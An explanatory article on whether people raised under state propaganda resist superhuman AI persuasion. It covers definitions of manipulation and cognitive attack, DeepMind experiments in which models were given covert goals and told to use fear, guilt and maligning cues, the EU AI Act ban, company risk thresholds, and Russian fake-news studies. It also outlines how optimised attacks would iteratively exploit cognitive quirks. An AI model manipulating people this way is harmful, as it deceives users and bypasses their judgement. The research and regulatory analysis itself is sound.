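# Resistance of Ordinary Populations to Superhuman Persuasion and Cognitive Attack

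## Persuasion, media manipulation and cognitive attack

Resistance to persuasion is the degree to which people's beliefs and actions stay unchanged when someone or something tries to change them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now persuade people, and in some experiments they do it better than skilled humans. A large part of the world's population has spent years under governments that censor the news and spread propaganda. People who write about AI disagree on whether that experience would protect anyone against a persuader more capable than any human, partly because they use a few key terms, especially "persuasion", "manipulation" and "cognitive attack", to mean different things.

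### Kinds of influence

Persuasion changes someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, and leaves that person able to examine the reasons and reject them. A woman who shows her neighbour two winters of heating bills, hoping he will insulate his roof, is persuading him. He can check the bills and still decide that his roof is fine. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons to examine, from manipulation, which avoids that examination by deceiving them.

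Manipulation changes beliefs or actions by deceiving people or by getting round their judgement. A used-car dealer who winds back an odometer is manipulating buyers, and a mother who makes her son feel guilty for moving abroad is arguably manipulating him. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) separates persuasion from manipulation by how the affected person sees the change. A persuaded person understands how and why the belief changed and can endorse the change, while a manipulated person feels "played" on finding out. This test is less useful when victims never find out, or when the manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Philosophers have variously defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, without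 settling on one account. They mostly agree that it differs from coercion, which works by force or threats.

Many AI researchers use "persuasion" more broadly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it to cover both "rational persuasion" and manipulation, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. The broad usage matters for interpreting experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after a conversation with a model, whether through facts, tricks or both. A large change on such a measure doesn't show which kind of influence caused it.

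Media manipulation changes what a whole population reads, sees and hears, through censorship, propaganda, selective framing and repetition. For example, an evening news programme might lead all week with the opening of a new factory and never mention the strike at the old one. Every sentence may be true, and viewers may reason well from what they hear, but they still end up with a false picture of the town's economy.

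A cognitive attack is a deliberate attempt to change belief or behaviour by exploiting a weakness in how people perceive, remember, feel or decide. A common example is the telephone scam in which a caller poses as the bank's fraud department, warns that thieves will empty the account within ten minutes and keeps the victim on the line. The scam works largely because of the deadline, since a frightened person in a hurry is unlikely to hang up and ring the bank. Most cognitive attacks are therefore also manipulation, but cognitive attack is the narrower term because it requires the attacker to choose a weakness and build the message around it.

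### Beyond meaning and channels

Makers of familiar propaganda control which stories reach the public and how often, and they shape meaning through words, images, symbols and stories. The second method is called semiotic manipulation. A classic practitioner was Edward Bernays, the pioneer of public relations, who tied products to people's sense of themselves. *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* describes how Bernays hired women to smoke cigarettes as a publicity stunt. To the extent that the stunt worked, it did so without any argument for smoking, by changing what a cigarette in a woman's hand symbolized.

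Yin and Heng, in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, write that traditional psychological operations, such as dropping leaflets or broadcasting disinformation, manipulate what people see and hear, while cognitive operations target how people reason about it. On this view, an attacker could optimise a message to exploit how people perceive, remember, feel or choose.

Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon gives its survival rate as 90% than when the surgeon gives its fatality rate as 10%. The two statements carry the same information, and a fact-checker would pass both. The wording affects the choice because of a quirk in how people weigh losses against gains.

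In an optimised attack, the attacker would search for such quirks by writing many versions of a message, observing which ones change behaviour, keeping and combining those, and repeating the process, perhaps separately for each target. The attacker would not need to understand why the successful versions work.

Even then, the target must understand the message, as the frightened bank customer must understand the words "your account" before fear can have any effect. It is therefore useful to say that an attack exceeds semiotic manipulation when its meaning and the target's reasons for accepting it do not account for the size of the effect. Correcting a falsehood fixes what a message says, and a second newspaper makes up for a faulty channel, but a patient who had both would still be exposed to the surgeon's choice of percentages.

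Some security writing claims much stronger influence than framing effects. *Quantifying the Engagement Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks* (2025) describes such attacks as sending content to a victim's "subliminal cognition", and reports Chinese military interest in hidden psychological operations and "unconscious control". Military interest is poor evidence that these methods work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that popular and sometimes philosophical accounts have almost certainly exaggerated the power of subliminal advertising and hypnosis wildly.

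Claims about influence stronger than framing effects but short of mind control are often speculative. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recommended a scheme by K. Melton that divides human cognition into five layers, by analogy with a computer system. Melton places most "exploits" in a fast, automatic layer between perception and conscious thought, roughly what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. If a message could produce behaviour directly from that layer, people would act on it before they could doubt it. Several of Schneier's readers objected that comparisons between brains and computers tend to confuse, and that a confident map of the mind from someone who is not a neurologist deserves caution. The objection has force, because although reflexes such as ducking a ball do bypass deliberation, they are very different from decisions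 such as changing one's vote.

According to Yin and Heng, a victim of cognitive attack may feel fully in control because the attack targets the faculties that would notice it. If they are right, asking people whether a message manipulated them reveals little, and researchers have to compare people who received the message with similar people who did not.

### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary of cognitive attack began in computer security, with a forged press release. On 25 August 2000 the distribution service Internet Wire received an email that appeared to come from the technology company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the release without checking it, financial news services passed it on, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax. The company lost and regained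 about $2.5 billion in market value within hours.

Schneier (2000) called this a "semantic attack", the third in a series after physical attacks, which hit computers and wires, and syntactic attacks, which exploit flaws in software. Semantic attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". He credited the three-part scheme to Libicki (1994), in *The Mesh and the Net*, an essay on the future of war. Libicki had been thinking of misinformation slipped into exchanges between software agents, and Schneier applied the idea to human readers. Machines still played a part in the Emulex hoax, where the investors who lost most were those whose computers held preprogrammed orders to sell.

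The term "cognitive hacking" appeared almost immediately afterwards. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003), a chapter that built on their 2002 article of the same name, defined it as an attack on a computer or information system that succeeds only by changing users' perceptions and, through them, their behaviour. The attacker need not break into anything. Its leading example was also Emulex, and it counted fraud and propaganda on the web as further cases. The term therefore originally covered ordinary lies told over a network, and only later came to include messages designed to exploit how the mind works.

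Russian interference in the 2016 American election brought the phrase "cognitive hacking" into politics. Rand Waltzman, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, used it to describe the problem when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 27 April 2017, as Nextgov's *Senate cyber panel makes public debut* (2017) reported. He called the remedy "cognitive security" in the title of his testimony, *The Weaponization Of Information: The Need for Cognitive Security* (2017). Yin and Heng define cognitive security as protection against unauthorised access to, and hazardous influence over, processes such as perception, reasoning and judgement. The original case for it was that the internet had let any individual or group influence large numbers of people almost instantly and at low cost.

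NATO circles came to favour the term "cognitive warfare". Du Cluzel (2020), in a study sponsored by the alliance's Allied Command Transformation, contrasted it with information warfare, which aims to control the flow of information. Cognitive warfare, he wrote, is less an attack on what individuals think than on "the way they think". He wanted NATO to recognise a "human domain" of operations alongside land, sea, air, space and cyber. The study carried a disclaimer that it did not state the views of the command or of member nations, and NATO has not adopted cognition as a separate domain, but it has funded research on the subject. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from NATO's chief scientist, counts 20 such projects since 2022, involving more than 200 experts.

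That report still lists several competing definitions. It also treats cognitive warfare as broader than psychological operations, because an attacker need not have a specific audience in mind or know how behaviour will change. This breadth makes failure hard to identify when an attack has no intended result. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) complain that the field lacks a consistent definition and note that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to propose one. They judge a cognitive attack by its effects, which may appear within days as hesitation or error, or build up over years as a shift in whom people trust.

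The fourth strand came from the AI industry. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Superhuman persuasion here means persuasion clearly more effective than that of the best human persuaders at the same task. Altman did not say how it would work. A machine could out-persuade every human by making better arguments, without using any exploit.

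Less than three years later, the forecast looks accurate, at least for the tasks researchers have tried. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises four experiments in which AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans on policy questions and donations to charity. The experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that people who have heard lies all their lives will have learned to disbelieve a superhuman persuader. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a similar view from a friend of the author, that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, and that society pushes back. By this reasoning, a computer can be compromised suddenly, but a population that has caught its broadcasters lying about bread prices, casualties and election results has had time to grow suspicious of anyone with a message.

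If this is right, the same AI persuader should move such a population less than a similar one that grew up with a freer press. Within the population, it should move the people with the longest exposure least. Its effect should also shrink as its methods become familiar. How people respond to true messages depends on what they have learnt. They may have learnt discernment, the ability to believe true messages more often than false ones, in which case good evidence will still move them. If they have learnt general distrust instead, they will dismiss an accurate public-health warning along with the propaganda.

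The rival expectation is that experience of crude manipulation gives no protection against a new kind. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman recalled being warned never to believe himself immune to propaganda: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." On this account, people who live under a lying state learn to recognize specific signs, such as the newsreader's tone, the slogans, and the sudden silence about a disgraced minister. A patient conversational partner that answers their own questions shows none of these signs.

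If this is right, the two populations should shift by about the same amount. Neither a person's skill at seeing through state television nor their confidence should predict how well they resist the machine. A more pessimistic version predicts that people experienced with propaganda would do worse, because those who have given up on official sources may be more willing to trust one that seems independent.

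Both expectations are about how much difference experience makes, which is separate from how persuadable people are in general. Altman's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. He could be right about that even if people learn nothing useful from propaganda. Conversely, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies to the friend that societies do push back, but some powerful historical figures have taken them over anyway.

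A direct test would expose two populations that differ mainly in their history of propaganda to the same strong AI persuader and compare the results. No known published experiment has done this. The closest evidence comes from separate studies, including trials of AI persuaders on people in Western democracies and research on how Russians respond to their own state media.

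## What would count as an effective cognitive attack

Researchers who test AI persuaders often report success when answers to a survey question move by a few points, while a telephone scammer succeeds only by getting money. These outcomes justify very different levels of alarm, yet people cite both as evidence that the public is easy to manipulate. The position paper *AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* describes research on AI's cognitive effects as ad hoc and lacking a common framework.

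Seven questions help to separate strong attacks from weak or imaginary ones:

1. Did people who received the message change more than similar people who did not?
2. Did the change come through a weakness in their thinking, or through reasons they would endorse?
3. Does the message still work on people who know it is coming?
4. Does it work on most people, or only on a susceptible few?
5. Does the change last, or lead to an act that nobody can undo?
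6. Do people act against their own interests?
7. Does the persuader do better than the best humans?

A message that has no effect, or that works by giving people good reasons, is not a successful cognitive attack. The other five questions are about how much a successful attack should worry people.

### Effect and mechanism

Opinions drift even without a persuader. If support for a new tram line rises during a campaign, the cause may be the campaign or a jump in petrol prices. The standard remedy is a control group of similar people, chosen at random, who do not receive the message.

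The measured effect of an attack depends on what the control group does instead. When Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, their control group read cards that, like the chatbot, argued for one side. The experiment therefore measured what a conversation added to one-sided reading. On health questions, which concerned invented dietary supplements, the cards worked unusually well. A chatbot given a goal but not told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The same chatbot might have looked persuasive if the control group had read nothing.

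Even a well-chosen control group can't show why a message worked. A doctor's honest explanation of a vaccine may change more minds than any trick. Researchers can test a suspected exploit by comparing two messages that contain the same facts, only one of which uses the exploit. For example, they could send two versions of a fake bank warning, one with a ten-minute deadline and one without. If both fool the same number of people, the deadline didn't make the warning more effective.

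Another check is to explain the method to people afterwards and ask for their opinion again. Those who had good reasons for the belief should keep it, and those who feel tricked should tend to drop it. This check is imperfect because some people will defend a belief out of pride. The exploit must also change a belief or a choice, so a flashing image that triggers a photosensitive seizure is an attack on the brain but not persuasion.

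Akbulut and colleagues came close to the two-message comparison. They gave two versions of a model the same kind of covert goal, but told one to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy beliefs or behaviour. Outside public policy, the manipulative version did better on a few measures, including how often it reversed people's preferences between supplements.

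Results also varied by cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and maligning other groups with more. These correlations may not be causal; the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already refusing. Still, they are a reason not to infer how persuasion works from the persuader's intentions, since a model instructed to manipulate may change minds mainly with ordinary arguments.

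### Warnings and breadth

Many tricks stop working once people know about them. A bank can counter the ten-minute deadline with a poster, if customers remember it when the phone rings. An attack that still works after a warning is more serious because the easiest defence has failed. Warned participants are also the closest laboratory equivalent of people who have lived with propaganda and expect officials to mislead them.

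A warning can stop people from acting on a sensation even if they still have it. Someone who has measured the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer but would no longer bet on it. Researchers should therefore measure what warned people do as well as what they feel. They should also give the warning to people who then receive an honest message. If those people reject the honest message too, the warning has produced general distrust rather than discernment.

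An average is a poor guide to whether an attack works on most people. Suppose that average agreement with a claim rises by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved 6 points, or 6 people in 100 may have swung from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the rest ignored the message. The second result would be enough for a scammer who telephones thousands of people, but we would learn little from it about how an ordinary population resists. Evidence that AI can control "people" would have to look more like the first result, with a much larger shift.

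Ordinary persuasion also affects a broad range of people, however, so breadth isn't a sign of an exploit. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 experiments in which Americans and others received persuasive information about political issues. People moved slightly towards the information whatever their background, initial beliefs or ideology, and no subgroup showed evidence of moving the other way.

An attack that affects many kinds of people in one country may not do so in another. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons, results from India differed significantly from those in one of the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit money on health and policy questions, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A British result is therefore weak evidence about how a population with a different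 history of media and government would respond.

### Lasting harm and superhuman skill

A brief change of mind does no lasting harm unless the person acts on it, as when a voter is persuaded just before an election and changes her mind back just after. Researchers can check whether a change lasts by asking people again weeks later, or they can look for acts that can't be undone, such as a vote or a bank transfer. In the Emulex hoax, the false belief lasted only hours, but investors who sold at the bottom had permanent losses. A lasting change isn't by itself evidence of an exploit, since most of the changes from ordinary persuasion that Coppock studied lasted at least ten days.

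Acting against one's own interest is a more demanding standard. People can agree with a chatbot about farm subsidies without losing anything, and may do so out of politeness or because they never had a firm view. Akbulut and colleagues therefore gave participants small sums they could lose. In the policy experiments, participants could donate some or all of a $3, £3 or ₹180 bonus to a non-profit that, unknown to them, did not exist. But someone who gives money to a cause she now believes in is not obviously acting against her interests. Giving up the bonus for a trial of an unproven supplement is closer to meeting the standard, though the loss is still trivial.

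Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't ethically go much further, because doing so would inflict real harm on participants. The evidence on ruinous losses has to come from frauds and other real cases, which have no control groups. A single study is unlikely to satisfy all seven tests, so a strong case for an effective attack would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

An attack can do great damage without being superhuman, as telephone fraud already does. The comparison with the best humans matters because societies developed their defences, such as cooling-off periods and ordinary scepticism, against human persuaders. Clark reports that AI systems have already beaten expert humans at some tasks. A fair comparison must give both sides the same audience, time and resources. The online essay *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that human persuasion often involves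 giving people something they want in exchange. An AI system with a large budget for favours might therefore outdo a diplomat with no budget, even if it were no better with words.

### The European ban

European Union law already forbids some cognitive attacks by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" as well as purposefully manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

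- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

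Fines for breaking the prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's web page *Prohibited practices* describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding.

The law's strictest requirements concern how a technique works and what harm it causes. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, however effective it is. But the Commission also applies a principle from consumer law that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Under that principle, the ban could in theory cover the choice to present survival percentages rather than fatality percentages, or the reverse, if significant harm followed.

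An attack can be effective even if the victim is aware of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament led to a broader final text, which includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It also applies when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, for instance when a system has learned manipulative behavior from its training data.

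On other points the law requires less than a scientist would. Authorities need a plausible causal link between technique and harm, and evidence that the technique can distort behaviour may be enough. This lets regulators act before people get hurt, but it also means that a successful prosecution would not prove that an attack had worked. Authorities normally consider the "average" individual in the affected group, which may be small, but they may consider particular individuals if the system tailors its messages closely. Long-lasting or irreversible harm is more likely to count as significant, and superhuman skill is not a criterion.

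The Act allows experiments that would supply better evidence. It exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli as an example.

### Thresholds at AI companies

AI companies ask the narrower question of whether a model could help cause harm on a very large scale. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially" alter what people believe and do in high-stakes settings as they talk to it. The change must also be likely to lead to severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

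That comparison resembles one with a control group, and "systematically" suggests more than a few lucky successes. But the definition doesn't include numbers or specify whether the model must succeed with people who know what it is trying to do. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It also argues against costlier measures to prevent theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and considers "social defenses" viable. Its policy therefore rests partly on the assumption that populations can resist.

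OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion for a time from the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, starting in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive.

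OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. It lists three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. For manipulation, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

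Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists harmful manipulation among the risks its Frontier Compliance Framework covers, although Anthropic did not list it when it announced the framework. As of 2026, Google's written threshold has no numbers, and OpenAI has a definition but no threshold. An outsider could not use either to decide from an experiment whether a model had exceeded a limit.

### Linch's four tiers

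*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) ranks persuaders rather than attacks, using four tiers of ability. The lowest tier is the median human. The second is the median professional at a given task, such as a salesperson making sales. The third is the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The fourth, "genuinely superhuman" persuasion, is meaningfully better than all of these in several important dimensions. Linch guesses that present AI sits between the two lowest tiers.

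Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include deception, capturing people's attention, building relationships and even inventing religions. This breadth helps in judging how much power a persuader might have, but the tiers don't measure cognitive attack. A machine could reach the top tier using only good arguments, and a crude scam that frightens pensioners is a cognitive attack even though it ranks at the bottom.

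The tiers are also hard to apply to a persuader with uneven abilities. An AI system might be more persuasive than any human in a ten-minute text conversation but worse than a mediocre politician at keeping a coalition together for a year. Any claim of superhuman persuasion should therefore specify the task.

### Measuring the size of an effect

Research on persuasion commonly uses two measures. A percentage-point shift is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who met the persuader and a control group. The persuasion rate is the share of people a message convinces, among those it reaches who were not already convinced.

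The total shift and the number of converts can give different impressions of the same experiment. Suppose that anyone above 50 counts as convinced. A person who moves from 49 to 51 adds two points to the total shift and counts as a convert. Another who moves from 60 to 90 adds 30 points but doesn't count as a convert, because they were already above 50.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the persuasion rate as

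f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who end up convinced, eT and eC are the shares who saw the message, and y0 is the share who would be convinced with no message. Researchers often can't observe y0, so they use yC in its place.

Suppose a leaflet argues for a new tram line. Support is 40% in the control group, which doesn't see the leaflet, and 46% in the treatment group, where everyone reads it. The leaflet raised support by 6 points, but 40% of people would have supported the line anyway. Dividing 6 by the remaining 60 gives a persuasion rate of 10%.

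The correction can make a large difference. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. They also describe a 1998 field experiment with 29,380 voters in New Haven, in which door-to-door canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6% and mailed cards with the same content had a rate of 1.0%.

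The formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that the common measure does not, in general, give the true rate for any part of the population. Suppose that 70% of the leaflet's readers already supported the tram, because supporters are keener to read about it, and that the leaflet raised support among readers by 6 points. It then convinced 6 of every 30 doubters who read it, a rate of 20%, but a researcher who used the general population's 40% support would calculate 10%.

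Outside the laboratory, the greatest difficulty is that most people never see most messages. If 5% of the city reads the tram leaflet, and readers resemble everyone else, citywide support rises by 5% of 6 points, or 0.3 points, although the persuasion rate is still 10%.

To detect a difference of δ between two groups, a study needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/δ² people in each, where p is the share who support the proposal. That sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.4, a 6-point difference needs about 1,070 people per group. A difference of 0.3 points is 20 times smaller and needs 400 times as many people, or about 427,000 per group.

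Even a large study can miss the effect of a powerful message. If the leaflet convinced a third of the doubters who read it, citywide support would rise by one percentage point. A survey with 10,000 people in each group would fail to detect that rise about 70% of the time. When researchers find no effect of propaganda or an influence operation on a whole population, they may have shown that it changed little overall, but not necessarily that the people who saw it resisted.

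Advertisers face the same problem. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Lewis and Reiley on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, some of whom were eligible to see a retailer's advertisements. Only 64% of the eligible users saw them. The eligible group's purchases were 3% higher than the control group's, but even in so large a trial that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A further analysis, based on who had seen the advertisements, found a significant increase.

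## Whether living under propaganda makes people harder to persuade

In Columbia Journalism Review's *How does propaganda work?* (2023), Anton Shirikov, a political scientist who used to work as a journalist in Russia, describes two popular but opposite opinions about Russians. One is that state propaganda has brainwashed the country. The other, which also goes back to the Soviet era, is that people who hear lies repeatedly learn to recognise them. Shirikov says the truth is somewhere in the middle and that Russians are "not really that different from people in most other countries".

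If he is right, long experience of propaganda has neither ruined people's judgement nor protected it. His evidence comes from surveys about news headlines. Headlines are much less persuasive than a chatbot that answers back, so the surveys mainly measure one part of resistance, the ability to tell a true message from a false one.

### A quiz about fake news

In August 2019, and again in May and June 2020, social media advertisements invited Russians to test how well they could spot fake news. People who clicked saw 16 short news items, marked each one true or false and received a score at the end. Shirikov (2022) argues in his doctoral thesis, *How Propaganda Works*, that the game encouraged honest answers because players who wanted a good score had a reason to say what they believed rather than what sounded loyal.

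More than 60,000 people made over a million judgements about 74 headlines. Some headlines flattered Russia or disparaged the West, such as a false report that Pope Francis had given Vladimir Putin a medal that the Vatican awards once a century. Others embarrassed the Kremlin, such as a true report that Putin had signed a law giving himself lifetime immunity from prosecution. The rest were politically neutral.

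In the 2020 quiz of 50 headlines reported in *Filtering the News* (Shirikov 2024), Russian participants believed true stories 55% of the time and false ones 33% of the time. In similar studies in the United States and in a group of 16 countries, the figures were 57–60% and 30–32%. Russians were therefore about average, or slightly below, at telling true stories from false ones.

Politics made a much larger difference than nationality. Putin's supporters believed false propaganda stories 41% of the time, compared with 31% for opposition-minded respondents. About 74% of his supporters believed an invented report that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife". They also believed true critical stories almost 40% less often than opposition-minded respondents, and only about 15% of them believed the report about Putin's immunity. The two groups judged neutral stories about equally well,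 so Putin's supporters weren't worse at judging news in general.

Shirikov's thesis drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same surveys. It put overall accuracy at 51%, hardly better than guessing. Participants spotted only 47% of false stories in 2019 and 61% in 2020, whereas the figures he published later imply 67% for 2020. He suggests that the choice of stories may explain part of the difference between the two years. Such results probably depend a good deal on which headlines a researcher picks, so a gap of two or three points between countries shouldn't carry much weight.

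The participants were also better educated than most Russians, and fewer of them supported Putin. When Shirikov put four of the headlines to a more typical online sample, accuracy was lower on all four, falling from 39% to 24% on one of them. The quiz is therefore more likely to overstate ordinary Russians' accuracy than to understate it.

Within Russia, people who relied on state television judged fewer of the quiz's headlines correctly than people who relied on independent media. The gap was more than 11 percentage points in 2019 and about 7 in 2020. People choose what to watch, so television may not have caused the gap. But if exposure to propaganda trained people to see through it, the state television viewers should have done better.

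### Discernment and distrust

Someone who calls every headline false will reject the true ones along with the false ones, so a single accuracy score can't distinguish that person from someone who guesses.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates discernment from general distrust. It assumes that each story strikes a reader as more or less plausible, that true stories seem more plausible on average, and that the reader believes any story above a personal threshold. If H is the share of true stories that people believe, and F is the share of false stories that they believe, then

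d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d′, measures discernment and is zero for someone who believes true and false stories equally often. The second, c, measures general distrust. It is zero for someone who leans towards neither belief nor disbelief, and positive for someone who leans towards disbelief.

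In the 2020 quiz, z(0.55) ≈ 0.126 and z(0.33) ≈ −0.440. Therefore

d′ ≈ 0.126 + 0.440 ≈ 0.57

c ≈ −½ (0.126 − 0.440) ≈ 0.16

For the other countries, the midpoints of the ranges are 58.5% and 31%, which give z-values of about 0.215 and −0.496. Therefore

d′ ≈ 0.215 + 0.496 ≈ 0.71

c ≈ −½ (0.215 − 0.496) ≈ 0.14

By these figures, Russians were slightly less discerning than people elsewhere and almost exactly as distrustful. A reader with no bias toward answering true or false might judge 100 headlines, half of them true. She would get about 61 right with the Russian d′ of 0.57 and about 64 with the d′ of 0.71 found elsewhere. This is only an illustration, because the figures are averages over many people and the studies used different headlines. Still, if living under propaganda had made Russians good at judging headlines, their d′ should be clearly higher than other people's, and if it had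 made them disbelieve everything, their c should be clearly higher.

The pattern is sharper when the averages are split by political camp. Shirikov's thesis reports how each camp judged stories that went against its own side. Critics of Putin believed 48% of true pro-Kremlin stories, and his supporters believed 28% of true critical ones. Both camps spotted about 70–75% of the false stories from the other side, so the table uses an assumed belief rate of 27.5% for those stories.

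| Who judged what | True stories believed | False stories believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russians, all headlines | 55% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| People elsewhere, all headlines | 58.5% | 31% | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Putin's critics, pro-Kremlin stories | 48% | 27.5% | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Putin's supporters, critical stories | 28% | 27.5% | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Putin's critics were more suspicious than average of pro-Kremlin news but could still tell true stories from false ones. His supporters rejected nearly all critical news and were about as likely to believe a false critical story as a true one. Each category contained only a handful of headlines, so the exact values are uncertain, but the supporters' distrust was clearly aimed at one side. It would protect them from a persuader they took for an opponent, truthful or not, but not from one who seemed to be on their side.

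### Sound habits in a controlled press

Teachers of media literacy often recommend trusting outlets with a good reputation and checking whether other sources confirm a story. Both habits work when outlets are independent of the government and of each other. In early 2022, Shirikov asked Russians to judge 33 news items and explain their reasons. People who relied on either habit believed more falsehoods.

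Many respondents called the state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS "authoritative" or "reliable" when they explained why they had believed a false story. Some trusted the agencies even when a story struck them as absurd. One asked, "Did TASS really publish this? Are you serious?" But when a story about electoral fraud came from the liberal radio station Echo of Moscow, respondents dismissed the station as biased.

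Confirmation fails when news sources copy one another. Suppose a news agency is three times as likely to carry a true story as a false one. A reader who starts with even odds and finds the story there should think it 75% likely to be true. If three such agencies check the story independently and all carry it, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of them only copy the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, but a reader who doesn't know about the copying will still feel 96% sure.

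Russian state channels repeat each other. *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) compared the main evening news on Channel One and NTV on 15 September 2016, three days before a parliamentary election. Both programmes covered almost the same items, including alleged doping by American athletes, in a different order. TV Rain, an independent online channel, instead covered two Russian corruption scandals. A viewer who checked the large channels for confirmation of those scandals would have found none, and might reasonably have concluded that TV Rain had made them up.

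Following a wider range of news sources helped only partly. In Shirikov's quizzes, people who followed both state and independent media did better on true stories than those who followed only state media, but they were worse than most other groups at spotting false ones.

Knowing that a source was biased didn't necessarily make people distrust it, either. In another survey of 2,100 Russians, Shirikov found that 58% of Putin's supporters admitted that Channel One was not independent of the authorities, but 89% of those who admitted it still called its coverage mostly accurate. Most of the supporters had also heard of at least some independent outlets, so ignorance of the alternatives doesn't explain their trust. *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (Shirikov and Syunyaev, 2024) examines whether lessons about media bias would change their minds.

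Shirikov (2022), in *Rethinking Propaganda*, argues that state media gained this trust by telling viewers things they already believed about the humiliations of the 1990s, the hostility of the West and victory in the Second World War. Viewers concluded that the channels were on their side. The aim was more to keep Putin's supporters than to convert sceptics, since he was popular in his first years in power, when his control of the media was still fairly weak.

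Shirikov tested part of this account by randomly attaching the logos of state and independent outlets to the same headlines. Putin's supporters were 2–3 percentage points more likely to believe a story under a state logo, and a nationally representative survey of about 1,600 people gave a similar result. Among strong supporters, the advantage seemed to vanish when the story criticised Russia, although the statistical evidence for this was not firm. A logo affects belief much less than a story's politics does. But the logo effect helps explain why people might learn so little from years of propaganda, because many viewers don't experience it as a series of lies.

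### Lies that people can check

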